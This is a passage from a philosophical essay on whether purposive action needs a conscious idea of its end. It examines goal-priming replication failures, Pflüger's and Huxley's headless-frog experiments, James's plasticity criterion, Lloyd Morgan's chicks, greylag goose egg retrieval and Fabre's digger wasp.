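People can tell us what they expect, and experimenters can also give them the devaluation test. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants use a joystick to tilt a pictured vending machine left for one result and right for another. They must correctly answer six questions in a row about which tilt brings which result. The experimenters then tell them that one result is worth fewer credits and let them choose, without showing them what they get. Because both actions involve the same machine, attraction to an object can't explain a preference for one of them. But participants have to know which tilt brings which result and hear about the change in value, so a good score doesn't show whether anyone could choose the more valuable result without that awareness.

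Skilled actions are a more natural place to look. Custers and Aarts (2010), in *The Unconscious Will*, point out that we reach for a cup of coffee without knowing which muscles we are using, and that people drive to the office while thinking of something else. They explain this with the old idea that if a movement has often produced a certain result, thinking of the result comes to prepare the movement. A person with the coffee in mind can then rely on what she has learned to make the movements.

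This mechanism explains how someone can act without foreseeing each step, but it doesn't by itself make the act purposive. de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, distinguish two ways an idea of a result could lead to an action. The idea may call up the action that produced the result before, or the person may consider an action, recall what it brings and judge whether that is worth having. The first process could occur even when the person no longer wants the result. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* discusses this as a possible explanation for experiments in which a cue associated with a result prompts the matching response even after the result has lost its value. If that explanation is right, an idea of the result helps cause the act, but the act may not be done for the sake of that result.

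### Goals that people don't know they have

Custers and Aarts go further and claim that people can start pursuing a goal without being aware of it. Much of the evidence comes from *priming*, in which exposure to a word or picture makes related ideas more active. In *The Automated Will*, Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues (2001) reported five experiments in which they tried to activate a goal this way. In the first, 78 people searched for words in a puzzle. Some had a list that included words such as "win", "compete" and "succeed", while the others had neutral words such as "carpet". Those who had searched for the words about success found more words in later puzzles. Primed participants in other experiments persisted longer or switched more flexibly between ways of solving a problem. When questioned afterwards, they did not think the first task had affected the second.

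But the participants had read the words, and someone who reads "succeed" might consciously decide to try harder and later forget the decision or fail to connect it with the puzzle. To rule this out, other researchers showed words too briefly or faintly for people to see consciously. Custers and Aarts report that people drank more in a tasting task after being shown hidden words about drinking. In another experiment, people could earn money by squeezing a handgrip, and a picture of a coin showed whether a pound or a penny was at stake. They squeezed harder for the pound even when they could not consciously see the coin. Custers and Aarts also note that hidden primes usually changed what people did without changing how motivated they later said they had been.

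Independent attempts to repeat Bargh's experiments did not reproduce the original results. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) repeated the word puzzle with more people and kept the experimenter from knowing who had received which words. Among the 98 participants they analysed, those given achievement words found 17.8 words on average and those given neutral words found 19.4, a small difference in the opposite direction from Bargh's result. Bargh and colleagues had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris and colleagues tested that with 66 people and again found no effect.

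One failure could be due to chance, so several groups have combined many studies. They measure the size of an effect with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individuals typically vary). A *d* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) combined 133 studies of words connected with an action or goal. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 351 studies and included primes such as money and religion. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) covered only close replications, in which researchers tried to follow an earlier experiment as exactly as possible.

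| Evidence | Average effect (*d*) |
| --- | --- |
| Weingarten and colleagues, 352 effects | 0.33 to 0.35 |
| Dai and colleagues, all 862 effects | 0.37 |
| The same, hidden primes only (136 effects) | 0.41 |
| The same, preregistered studies only (13 effects) | 0.02 |
| The same, all effects, assuming severe bias towards positive results | 0.03 |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues, 18 replications with an original author | 0.40 |
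| The same, 52 replications by independent teams | 0.002 |

The average effect for hidden primes seems to support unconscious goals, but it may be inflated because researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that worked. Preregistered studies leave less room to pick out a favourable result, since researchers commit to a plan beforehand. Dai and colleagues reply that thirteen preregistered effects are too few to settle anything. They are right that the sample is small, and the true average for such studies could plausibly be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.24. They are also right that the overall effect survives several corrections for publication bias, but it almost vanishes if selection was severe and favoured only results in the expected direction. That possibility deserves more weight than they give it, because a researcher who expects a prime to increase effort is unlikely to publish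 an experiment in which it reduced effort.

The replications are harder to explain away. Defenders of priming say that it depends on subtle features of the setting, which another team may fail to reproduce. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that all 52 independent attempts, involving more than 160 researchers, would then have to have met some unknown obstacle. Their review covers many kinds of priming besides goals and doesn't directly test the experiment with the coins, but it makes it hard to believe in a general effect as large as the one Bargh and colleagues reported.

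Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critique of the analysis by Dai and colleagues, objects that about 84 per cent of the effects came from visible primes, and that only about 38 per cent came from studies that questioned participants closely about what they had noticed. Even a reliable average would then be weak evidence about unconscious goals. Replication Index's *Gary Latham* (2026) discusses an organisational psychologist who began as a sceptic and later reported successful priming at work. But Shanks and Vadillo's *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (2021) questions the workplace evidence. It considers thirteen field studies, with only 683 participants in total.

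One result in the analysis by Dai and colleagues resembles the rat experiments. If a prime works by activating a goal, it should lose its effect when the goal loses its value. Primes closely connected with an action fit this prediction, with an estimated effect of 0.38 when experimenters left the goal's value alone and −0.45 when they lowered it. Primes such as money showed no such drop. This is the right kind of evidence, but there is little of it, because 89 per cent of the studies did not manipulate the goal's value. It also comes from a literature that independent teams have been unable to reproduce.

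### Inheriting a purpose from an earlier intention

Even if some of these effects are real, a defender of conscious purpose can reply that the participants had already agreed to solve puzzles or squeeze a handgrip. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* separates conscious decisions under an unconscious influence from decisions that are themselves unconscious, and puts achievement priming in the first group. On this view, the prime changes how hard people try, but the purpose comes from what they consciously agreed to do.

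The same reply applies to a well-known experiment that Custers and Aarts describe, in which people moved a finger whenever they chose. Their brains began preparing the movement before they were aware of deciding to make it, but they had already understood the instructions and agreed to move a finger at some point. Similarly, the absent-minded driver decided at breakfast to go to the office, and each turn of the wheel seems to get its purpose from that decision.

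This is a good reply to the experiments, but it changes the claim. The driver has already made his decision by the time he reaches a junction. That decision can still explain why he turns left, but only because it produced a lasting state that now guides him towards the office while he thinks about something else. So whatever represents the end at the junction need not be a conscious idea. The defender no longer claims that an agent must consciously foresee the end when he acts, only that someone must have consciously foreseen it earlier.

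Even the weaker claim has problems. If the driver means to stop at a shop on his way home but forgets and takes his usual route, his turns can't inherit their purpose from his latest intention, because they go against it. Perhaps they inherit it from the first few times he drove home, but then it is hard to see how inheriting a purpose differs from having a habit. A rat can have a habit whether or not it ever had a conscious intention. The reply also doesn't explain inborn behaviour, unless animals can inherit purposes from their ancestors' efforts, as Ward believed.

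If "conscious" means felt, the driver's case makes premise 5, that an idea of an end is conscious, doubtful in the same way as the distracted walker's, and we don't need priming experiments to show this. Someone could insist that the driver has a faint feeling of heading for the office which he doesn't notice, but it is difficult to see what could count against that claim.

If "conscious" means available for report and reasoning, neither of them is a counterexample. A counterexample would be a person whose behaviour depends on the value of some result although she can't say, even when asked, that she is pursuing it. The priming experiments seemed to provide such cases, but so far they have not done so reliably. Premise 5, read in this sense, has therefore not been convincingly refuted, but that isn't evidence that it is true.

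The rat results make this second reading less helpful to the argument than it seems. A rat can't report anything, but it can combine what it has learned about the lever with what it has learned about the food, and use the result to decide whether to press. If that is enough to make its idea of the food "conscious", premise 5 is easy to accept, but it no longer implies that the rat feels anything about the food beforehand. If the idea must also be reportable to count as conscious, the rat's idea of its end is not conscious, and premise 5 is false.

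## Reflexes in a frog without a brain

A rat that presses a lever out of habit still has a brain, so someone could insist that an idea of food guides it. That is harder to believe of a headless frog. If a headless frog acts for an end, then either something other than an idea can stand in for the end, and premise 4 is false, or a spinal cord can have ideas. The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger argued for the second possibility in *Die sensorischen Functionen des Rückenmarks der Wirbelthiere* (1853), a book on the sensory functions of the spinal cord.

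### Acid on a headless frog

Physiologists already knew that a headless frog will wipe acid off its skin. The usual explanation was that the body contains ready-made mechanisms for useful movements, which the brain normally triggers but an irritant can trigger alone. Pflüger agreed that a useful movement proves nothing about consciousness, so he looked at what happens when the movement stops being useful. He reasoned that a mechanism will repeat the same motions whether or not they still achieve anything, while a movement made for an end will give way to a different one that achieves it.

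Pflüger collected several hundred large frogs from around Berlin and worked in December and January, when headless frogs move most vigorously. He cut off each head below the medulla, the lowest part of the brain, and gave the frog time to recover. Then he put a droplet of acetic acid on the inside of one thigh, just above the knee. The frog bent that leg, stretched the other one and rubbed the acid away with the back of its toes. He saw this forty or fifty times, always in the same form.

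Pflüger then prepared another frog in the same way, cut off the lower part of the leg and put acid on the same spot. At first the frog bent the leg and moved the stump about, as if the foot were still there. Then its movements became restless. Quite often it stretched the injured leg, bent the good one and wiped the acid off with the sole of the remaining foot. Sometimes it bent the injured leg further and rubbed the thigh against its side. Not every frog succeeded. When one seemed to be failing, he pressed its good foot against the injured thigh, away from the acid, and let go. The frog then moved the foot to the acid and wiped.

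Acid stays on the skin longer when there is no foot to remove it, so the stronger irritation might set off a second reflex. Pflüger tested this by repeatedly putting fresh acid on intact legs. The frogs kept using the same foot until the skin no longer responded. He concluded that he was dealing with animal fragments that could feel and will.

The control is a good one, but it doesn't rule out an explanation in which nothing in the frog wants anything. A frog with both feet wipes off the acid each time, which interrupts the irritation, and its foot touches the sore spot. A frog with a stump gets neither the relief nor the touch. The nerves of the spinal cord could be connected so that another leg moves when wiping brings no relief, which would explain both results.

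Pflüger's other experiments have a similar weakness. When he held a flame to one side of an eel's severed tail, the tail bent away from it. He believed that a true reflex contracts muscles on the irritated side, which would bend the tail into the flame. To confirm this, he gave eels strychnine, which causes convulsions, and their tails struck the flame, sometimes hard enough to put it out. So he classed the ordinary withdrawal as voluntary. But the experiment shows only that the tail can respond in two ways and that strychnine produces the harmful one.

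### Training that outlasts the brain

Before Pflüger's book, the German philosopher Rudolf Lotze had argued that the mind plays little part in such movements. In an article that Pflüger quotes, Lotze says that a man asked how to get an object out of his windpipe will probably think of cutting the windpipe open before he thinks of coughing. Pflüger replied, fairly, that finding one useful movement independent of the will doesn't show that all useful movements are.

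According to *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016), Lotze then responded to the frog experiments by suggesting that experience had trained the frog's nervous system while it still had a brain. On this view, the headless frog changes feet mechanically, because it learned to do so earlier. It resembles the absent-minded driver, who is still guided by an earlier decision.

But it is hard to see when the frog could have had the training. If an experimenter lays a headless frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises its other leg into the same odd position and wipes, a movement few frogs can have practised. Lotze could say that the frog had learned something more general, such as how to bring a foot to any part of its body, but he would need evidence of that learning. Pflüger mentions that animals with a very short infancy move their limbs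 almost as effectively as adults when they are newly born or hatched, which counts against it.

An inborn mechanism would explain this better, and natural selection could explain the mechanism. Frogs that cleared irritants off their skin by whatever means were available would have been more likely to survive. Neither man had this explanation available in 1853, six years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Like an explanation by habit, it accounts for the behavior by past successes instead of an idea of the end, but the frog's ancestors had those successes, not the frog itself.

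### How much brain was left

Early reports often described a frog simply as "decapitated", which could mean several different operations. Later experimenters were more careful, and Klein collects what they found:

| What the frog keeps | What it can still do | What it no longer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything except the cerebral hemispheres | Jump, swim, swallow, keep its balance | Act without a stimulus, feed itself |
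| The medulla and spinal cord | Breathe, turn over when on its back, wipe off acid | Hop or crawl away from an irritant |
| The spinal cord only | Wipe off acid, change feet when it loses one | Breathe, turn over |

The physiologist William Rutherford reported in 1871 that Pflüger's experiment still works when the cut is below the medulla, so the frog does not need its brain to switch feet.

The frogs in the top row, those without hemispheres, showed some of the most impressive behaviour. The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz put one under water and turned a glass jar over it. The frog rose, met the glass, swam down again and came out under the rim. When he irritated such a frog on a table, with an obstacle between it and the light, it jumped around the obstacle. He also sewed up one leg of a frog and laid the frog on its back, and it still turned over, although this now required quite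 different movements. Goltz attributed intelligence to the parts of the brain that remained. These experiments provide little evidence about the spinal cord, but they show how much an animal can do without its hemispheres.

The brainless frog did less well in Goltz's heating experiment. It sat still while the water around it slowly warmed, whereas an intact frog tried to get out. Lewes thought the brainless frog had lost its sensitivity to temperature. *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action*, a letter written in reply to him, points out that if only the toes of such a frog are in the slowly heated water, it withdraws the leg. Removing the brain therefore cannot have made it insensitive to heat. Perhaps warming the whole body dulls the reaction, but that wouldn't explain why an intact frog still reacts.

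### Huxley's patient and Huxley's frog

The English biologist T. H. Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, used the frog to argue for the opposite conclusion to Pflüger's. He began with a man whose spinal cord has been severed in the middle of his back. The man cannot move his legs, and he feels nothing if someone burns or cuts his feet. But if someone tickles his soles, his legs draw up as vigorously as before the injury. This movement takes the feet away from the irritant, and it requires the muscles to contract in the right order and with the right force. Huxley was willing to call it purposive but held that it involved no consciousness.

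Huxley then considered a frog whose spinal cord had been cut across. It rubs acid off its side with the nearest foot, and if someone holds that leg, it eventually uses the other. Huxley thought that a whole frog able to reason could not act more purposively. But he reasoned that if the lower part of a man's spinal cord is not conscious, a frog's is unlikely to be either, so he called the frog "a mere insensible machine".

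The man is more useful as evidence than the frog because he can say what he feels. But his report comes from his brain, which the injury has cut off from the lower cord. If that cord had sensations of its own, he would still say that he felt nothing. Huxley admitted that logic could not refute someone who claimed that the lower cord was conscious, and he fell back on a legal maxim that treats what does not appear as if it did not exist. That is a sensible rule for a court, but it doesn't show that the cord lacks consciousness.

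His second argument was that pressure on the front of the brain ends consciousness, while damage to the spinal cord, however high up, only takes away sensation from the parts below. This shows that the consciousness people can report depends on the brain. Like his first argument, it doesn't rule out feeling in the cord, since the person could not report such feeling after the blackout.

Huxley also described a French sergeant, shot in the head at the battle of Bazeilles, who for four years had spells of fifteen to thirty hours. During a spell he walked, dressed and smoked as usual but showed no sign of pain when a doctor, Mesnet, ran pins into him. Once he sat down to write to his general. Mesnet pulled away the top sheet several times, and each time the sergeant carried on at the same point on the next sheet. After signing the last one, he went through the motions of rereading the letter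 and made corrections on the blank page where the missing words would have been.

The sergeant's corrections seem to have relied on an internal representation, because something must have preserved the layout of a letter that was no longer there. Huxley thought nobody could prove whether the sergeant was conscious, but that the frog made it reasonable to regard him as a machine. The comparison is weak, because the frog wipes only while an irritant is on its skin, whereas the sergeant corrected words that were gone.

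Huxley's best-known conclusion from such cases was that consciousness in animals is like the steam-whistle of a locomotive, which the engine produces but which doesn't help to drive it. He thought the same was true of people, and that the feeling of willing an act is only a sign of the brain state that causes it. If he was right, a conscious idea of the drink never moved the walker towards the tap. Conscious anticipation might accompany every purposive act without standing in for the end in any of them.

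The frog is poor support for such a large claim. Huxley said that it walks, hops and swims as well without consciousness as with it. But he also reported that a frog without hemispheres will starve rather than feed itself, although it swallows what someone puts in its mouth. Losing the hemispheres clearly changes the frog's behavior. The experiments don't show whether this happens because the frog is no longer conscious or because it has lost some unconscious process that the hemispheres carried out.

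### The same end by other means

The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), turned Pflüger's kind of test into a general criterion. He wrote that the mark of mentality is the "pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment". Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet they press against the card forever. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but he climbs a wall if one is in the way. An air bubble stays trapped under an upturned jar of water, while a frog swims down and around the rim. The filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block it, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path to reach it.

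James did not think every useful process showed intelligence. Digestion and plant growth benefit the organism, but he thought most people would attribute them to automatic machinery. He said physiologists attributed intelligence to the frog's spinal cord only after showing that the result stayed the same when the machinery changed. He explained the reasoning of Pflüger and Lewes with a double-barrelled shotgun. Pulling the right trigger does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. Similarly, if acid merely triggered the right leg, a frog whose right foot had been amputated should just wave the stump in the air. James noted that this sometimes happens.

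By this criterion, a frog shows mentality if it changes feet, but not if it only waves its stump. James did not draw this conclusion himself. He left open whether Pflüger and Lewes had interpreted their evidence correctly, and used the case to show which principle they relied on.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what we observe to what explains it. We observe plasticity, and James adds that in intelligent agents the idea of the unrealised end helps to determine what they do. That is true of Romeo, who could tell us about Juliet, but applying it to the frog assumes premise 4. The shotgun example makes the inference look safer than it is because the gun's two barrels are not connected. If a gunsmith connected them so that the left barrel fired whenever the right one failed, nobody would credit the gun with an idea of the target.

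The physiologist J. S. Haldane, who described Pflüger's experiment in his 1884 article *Life and Mechanism*, maintained that reflex action is fundamentally purposive. He may well be right, since natural selection plausibly favored the wipe because it clears irritants away. But it would not follow that the frog anticipates anything.

### How the foot finds the spot

Later work on "spinal" frogs, whose spinal cords are disconnected from their brains, has shown more about how they wipe. Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman (1980) irritated the far end of a frog's forelimb with electricity or a chemical and recorded how the hindlimb reached it. Some frogs lay on a flat surface and others hung from a support.

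The wipe had two stages. The hindlimb first took up an intermediate posture, which was the same wherever the forelimb was. It then moved to a final posture in which every joint of the leg except the hip was fully extended. The angle of the hip depended on the forelimb's position and also varied somewhat from one wipe to the next. When the irritation was on the back, the final postures followed the same pattern but the intermediate ones were different.

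A fixed connection between a patch of skin and a set of muscles could not do this, because reaching the same patch requires different movements when the forelimb is in different places. The cord must combine information about where the skin is irritated and how the body is arranged. This helps explain the frog with its leg in the air, which doesn't need to have practised that posture if its cord can use the position of whichever limb it has to reach.

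Something in the spinal cord arguably represents the position of the forelimb. When a stump moves as if it still had a foot, that representation may even be wrong, and Pflüger thought the frog must believe that it still had its leg. But this would be a representation of where the limb is now. The end is a clean patch of skin, which does not exist yet, and the wipe can succeed without anything in the frog representing it. The irritation starts the movement, the position of the limbs guides it, and once the acid is gone, nothing triggers another wipe.

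### Persistence, plasticity and value

Pflüger's frogs show persistence. They wipe again when acid comes back, and the frog with a stump keeps moving after its first attempt fails. They also show plasticity, since they clear the same spot with either foot or by rubbing it against the body. Negative feedback could explain much of both, if the frog keeps moving for as long as the irritation lasts. The frog would then resemble Sorley's creature fleeing discomfort, except that its movements are far from random and we don't know that it feels any discomfort.

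Neither Pflüger's experiments nor Goltz's included the outcome devaluation test that the rats passed. To run it on a headless frog, an experimenter would have to make the result of wiping less worth having while leaving the acid just as irritating, then see whether the frog wiped less before it had experienced the change. Washing the acid off would not work, because that removes the stimulus. Without such a test, the experiments give no reason to think that the frog's wiping depends on what clean skin is worth to it.

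The limited evidence on value points the other way. A frog in slowly heated water has more to gain from moving than a frog with a drop of acid on its thigh, yet it sits still. Even the sergeant, with most of his brain intact, drank vinegar and quinine as readily as water during his spells. But when Mesnet secretly replaced his ink with water, the sergeant stopped writing, looked at the pen, wiped it on his coat and dipped it again. He responded to whether his pen was working but not to what he was drinking, so we should not expect a single answer for everything a creature does.

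### Why changing feet does not show feeling

Lewes argued that whatever behaviour we take as the sign of sensation and will, experiments will find it in frogs without brains. He concluded that either headless frogs feel, or we have no reason to think that whole animals do. He supported this with a frog whose spinal cord he had cut halfway down the back. When he irritated the front half, it crawled off on its forelegs, dragging the rest of the body. When he irritated the back half, the hind legs made crawling movements while the forelegs lay still. If crawling away is a sign of feeling in the front half, it is hard to deny feeling to the back half.

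But Lewes preserved his dilemma partly by changing which signs he accepted. At first he accepted two, choice and spontaneity, meaning action from an inner impulse without an outside stimulus. Frogs without hemispheres lack spontaneity, and he later dropped it. Klein points out that Lewes defended this by arguing that "spontaneous" acts merely have inner stimuli or ones we fail to notice. That may be so, but an animal that goes looking for food still behaves differently from one that starves beside food, so Lewes can't say that every outward sign is the same in both.

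We also don't have to rely on a single sign of consciousness. Klein, borrowing an example from Bertrand Russell, compares such a sign to a card in a library catalogue. The card is good evidence that the book is on the shelf, though someone may have borrowed the book. We trust the catalogue because we have often checked the shelf. With feeling, each of us can check only our own case, where changing how we pursue a goal usually comes with some awareness of the goal. That gives us a reason to expect feeling in creatures built much like us, but it is a weak guide to a spinal cord on its own, where we can't check directly whether there is any feeling.

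More experiments of the same type would not show whether the frog feels anything. Suppose one headless frog feels the acid and another does not, but their spinal cords respond identically to irritation and limb position. Both will switch feet. The switch shows what the movement depends on, but the movement could depend on those things with or without feeling. So Pflüger was wrong to think he had proved sensation in the cord, and Huxley's confidence that the frog was insensible also went beyond the evidence. So did Ward's suggestion that reflexes began as conscious efforts, because a frog with dim feelings would wipe no differently from a frog with none.

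Pflüger also tried his experiment on a sleeping three-year-old boy. He tickled the boy's left nostril while holding down his left arm through a pillow. The boy had always used the hand on the tickled side before, but now he screwed up his face and reached across with his right. Pflüger took this to show a dim consciousness in sleep, and he cited the naturalist Georges Cuvier's point that forgetting a sensation doesn't prove that one never had it. Cuvier's point is correct, so even a subject who can talk may be unable to say the next morning whether he was conscious.

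Klein thinks both sides started from intuitions that fitted all the results, and that the dispute ended only when one side's way of doing science proved more productive. That productivity is a good reason for physiologists to study the cord as a mechanism, but it has no direct bearing on whether the cord feels.

If "conscious" means available for report and reasoning, we can at least look for relevant evidence. Lewes touched the eye of a frog that had kept only its medulla and cord, and it closed the eyelid. After three or four touches it raised a foreleg to push the object away, and when he continued it turned its head aside. It never hopped or crawled off, however long he went on. The irritation seems to have been available only to a few defensive movements. This interpretation needs some caution, because a frog that has lost its cerebellum may be unable to hop at all.

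## Instinct in a newly hatched chick, a goose and a digger wasp

A hen that has never hatched a brood will sit on a nest of eggs for three weeks. In *Psychology / Briefer Course*, James gives the usual definition of instinct as behaviour that brings about certain ends although the animal neither foresees them nor has learned what to do. If some acts fit this definition and have ends, then premise 4 is false, because the animal has no idea of the end to stand in for it. The headless frog had acid on its skin and dealt with it in seconds, whereas an instinctive act can go on for weeks, and an insect may die before the result of its act arrives.

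James explained the hen's patience by comparing her to a man at dinner. The man eats because the food tastes good and makes him want more, and he rarely thinks about nourishment. James thought that the hen, similarly, sees a nestful of eggs simply as the thing to sit on. He supposed that every step of an instinct feels right to the animal at the time and is done "for its own sake exclusively". He couldn't check what a hen feels, and he admitted that we can interpret her instincts only through our own. But the way people eat shows that a creature can want to do something useful without having its use in mind.

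In an animal with a memory, the definition fits only the first performance. James thought that a hen who has already hatched a brood can hardly sit blindly on her second nest, since the idea of chicks would encourage her. An insect that never sees her eggs hatch must lay them blindly every time. James says that once foresight plays a part, the animal acts partly "for the sake of its results", which suggests he would not have said this of the hen's first sitting. But the first sitting also produces chicks, and it is a better test of whether an act needs an idea of its end.

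### The first peck

Lloyd Morgan hatched chicks in an incubator so that they would have no help from a hen. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, he describes offering three bits of egg white to a chick about eighteen hours old. It seized the first bit at the fifth peck, knocked the second aside and seized the third at the third peck. Its aim was fairly good from the start but needed some practice.

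The chicks were much less discriminating about what they pecked. They pecked at the capital letters on the newspaper under their feet, their own toes and a burning cigarette end. They chased pieces of red-brown wool as eagerly as if they were worms, and lost interest only after eating some. They also ran through a tin of water without taking notice of it, until one of them, standing in the water, happened to peck at its toes. It then lifted its head and drank.

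If the chicks had been born with an idea of water as something to drink, they should have noticed the tin. They seem instead to inherit a tendency to peck at small things and a tendency to lift their heads when there is water in their bills. Crediting them with a very vague idea, such as "something to swallow", would explain nothing that the tendency to peck doesn't already explain.

The first peck was also the test case in Lloyd Morgan's dispute with Stout, who held that even a first sensation points to some source beyond itself. According to *Lecture IV. Reference*, Stout thought an animal has to be looking for connections before it can discover any.

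Lloyd Morgan argued the reverse. When the chick first sees the grain, it has not yet pecked anything, so pecking and tasting can't be part of what the grain means to it. An inherited mechanism makes it peck, and the feel and taste follow. The next time it sees a grain, the sight revives some of that experience with a feeling of "againness", and the sight refers to something for the first time.

Stout's argument is about the source of a sensation, whereas premise 4 is about the end of an act. When the chick first sees the grain, the grain is already there, but the chick has not yet swallowed it. So even if Stout is right that the first sight points to a source, he needed a separate argument to show that the first peck anticipates a meal.

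### The 1910 symposium

He gave one in the summer of 1910, when the Aristotelian Society, the British Psychological Society and the Mind Association held a joint meeting in London on instinct and intelligence. The other contributors were Lloyd Morgan, the psychologists Charles Myers and William McDougall, and the philosopher Herbert Wildon Carr, who spoke for Bergson's views.

Lloyd Morgan's main example was a young moorhen, which he describes again in *Instinct and Experience* (1912). He had tried for weeks, without success, to coax or frighten it into diving. When it was about nine weeks old and swimming in a Yorkshire stream, a puppy ran up barking, and the bird dived at once, exactly as moorhens do. He attributed the form of the dive to the bird's inherited nervous system, although he accepted that two months of experience also affected its behaviour.

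He then distinguished two ways in which a moment of the dive could have meaning for the bird. In primary meaning, what has just happened may still be present to the bird and colour what is happening now. In secondary meaning, the start of the dive may revive the later part before it comes, if the bird has dived before. Only secondary meaning involves pre-perception, and he called behaviour intelligent in so far as it depends on this. On its first dive, the bird has no earlier dive to remember, so it can't anticipate the later part in this way.

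Stout asked how, on this account, an animal could ever learn to foresee anything. A revived experience contains no more than the original did, so if the original involved no foresight, the revival should involve none either. The Scottish psychologist James Drever (1917), in *Instinct in Man*, examined the symposium papers closely and agreed. He could not see how association could add foresight that was missing the first time.

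The timing of the revival makes this less mysterious. The chick tastes the grain after its first peck, but the revived taste comes before its second. A state that occurs before a peck, and encourages or prevents it according to how the last one turned out, can function as an expectation without containing anything new. Stout may still be right that revival doesn't explain why expecting something *feels* like looking forward, but a chick could learn to avoid a bad mouthful whether or not we can explain that feeling.

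Stout took his evidence from one of Lloyd Morgan's own chicks, which had learned to pick out bits of yolk from bits of egg white. Lloyd Morgan mixed in orange peel cut to look like yolk. The chick seized a piece and dropped it, did the same with another, and then would not touch the peel. When he put yolk back, the chick left it alone for a while, looked at it doubtfully, touched a piece without taking hold, and finally ate. Stout thought a blind urge to peck and a blind urge to avoid could only combine or cancel out, not produce such a careful trial. But a peck that stops at a touch is roughly what we might expect if the two urges partly cancelled.

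The chick's refusal of good yolk is more suggestive, because it looks like a mistake about how the yolk would taste. It is still weaker evidence than the rats' behavior, because the rats had never received bad food for pressing, whereas the chick had pecked at something yellow and disliked it. That experience could have weakened the peck directly, without giving the chick any idea of how the yolk would taste.

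Stout also claimed that an intelligent interest in the end sustains and guides instinctive behaviour from start to finish. Drever thought this went too far. In his view, a conscious impulse may at first cover only one link in a chain of reflexes, and the workings of the body may provide the continuity of the whole. He also complained that Lloyd Morgan, and apparently Myers, equated having a conscious impulse with foreseeing its end. This correction is useful because a bird may feel strongly driven to sit on her eggs without any idea of chicks, so proving that she felt driven would not show that she anticipated anything.

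Myers (1910), in *Instinct and intelligence*, held that instinct and intelligence are one process seen from two standpoints. He argued that even instinctive behaviour appears to the animal itself, however imperfectly, to be directed at an end, while even intelligent behaviour appears mechanical to an outside observer. McDougall largely agreed. Lloyd Morgan suspected that he and Myers differed partly over definitions, and Drever thought that Myers had connected instinct and intelligence too easily by counting almost any experience as intelligence. Myers's idea also doesn't help us decide about the chick. We can imagine how pecking might seem to a chick, but we can do the same for a machine, and imagining a standpoint doesn't show that either has one.

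Carr accepted much of what the others said about impulse, but he thought it failed to explain the most elaborate instincts, which occur in lower animals such as insects. Bergson had credited these animals with a direct, intuitive knowledge, which plays much the same part as von Hartmann's unconscious idea. Drever objected that small changes in a situation can make an instinct go wrong, which we would not expect if the animal knew what it was doing. Two well-known sets of observations involve such changes.

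### An egg that is no longer there

In 1938 the biologists Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen published a study of how greylag geese retrieve their eggs. When an egg lies just outside the nest, the goose stretches out her neck, hooks the underside of her bill over the egg and draws it back towards her. Eggs don't roll straight, so she also makes small sideways movements to keep the egg from slipping away. If someone removes the egg once she has started to pull, she often continues to draw her bill back to the nest, but the sideways movements stop. She also doesn't make them when she retrieves a cylinder that rolls straight.

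Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that the sight of the egg releases the pull, which then runs its course, whereas the sideways movements depend on continuing contact with the egg. Even the sideways movements need not be guided by the end. They respond to where the egg is against the goose's bill at that moment, which doesn't require a representation of the egg in the nest. The pull leads to the nest, but once released it continues even if the egg is gone.

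When the goose loses contact with the egg, her sideways movements stop, so the loss must have registered somewhere in her nervous system, but it doesn't affect the pull. This counts against the suggestion that she is acting on a mistaken idea, as the walker does who goes to the tap when the water is off. The walker hasn't yet found out about the water.

The goose may still have had an idea of the result when she began. A tennis player may complete a serve after seeing the wind carry the ball out of reach, even though he had an idea of where he wanted it to go. Taking the egg away halfway through shows that the goose doesn't need an idea of a retrieved egg to keep pulling, but not whether such an idea helps her start. To test that, an experimenter would have to make a retrieved egg less valuable to her beforehand, without changing how it looked from the nest.

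### The wasp at her burrow

Digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* paralyse insects and store them underground as food for their larvae. In the species that the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched, the female leaves a cricket at the mouth of her burrow, goes down alone as if to inspect the burrow, then comes up and drags the cricket in. When Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while she was below, she brought it back to the entrance and went down alone again. Fabre wrote that he did this forty times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in.

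The story became famous through the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who coined "sphexish" for this kind of mindless routine. The wasp seems to be caring sensibly for her young until a trivial interference seems to reveal that she is an automaton. Dennett used her to express a common fear that humans might be automata too, only more complicated.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the observation to Fabre's 1879 report and followed later attempts to repeat it, the last of which he found in a 1985 publication. The results were much less tidy than the story, which leaves out the wasps that stopped repeating the inspection. Fabre himself had described another group of wasps that, after the cricket had been moved two or three times, dragged it in without inspecting the burrow again.

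As Keijzer notes, cognitive scientists regularly used the story as evidence that insect behaviour is highly rigid. The omitted wasps make it poor evidence for that, but they aren't evidence of foresight either, because a response that weakens with repetition would also break the loop. Repeating the inspection need not be stupid either. Outside an experiment, a cricket that has moved may mean that another animal is near the burrow, which would be a good reason to look again. We can't tell from the number of inspections whether the wasp has any idea what they are for.

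The answer may also depend on which end we mean. The wasp has perceived both her burrow and the cricket, so she might have some idea of the cricket lying inside. But her behavior surely serves to feed the larva, and if she never sees a larva feed, she can't have learned that one will eat the cricket. In this she resembles James's insect, whether she inspects the burrow once or forty times.

### Ends supplied by natural selection

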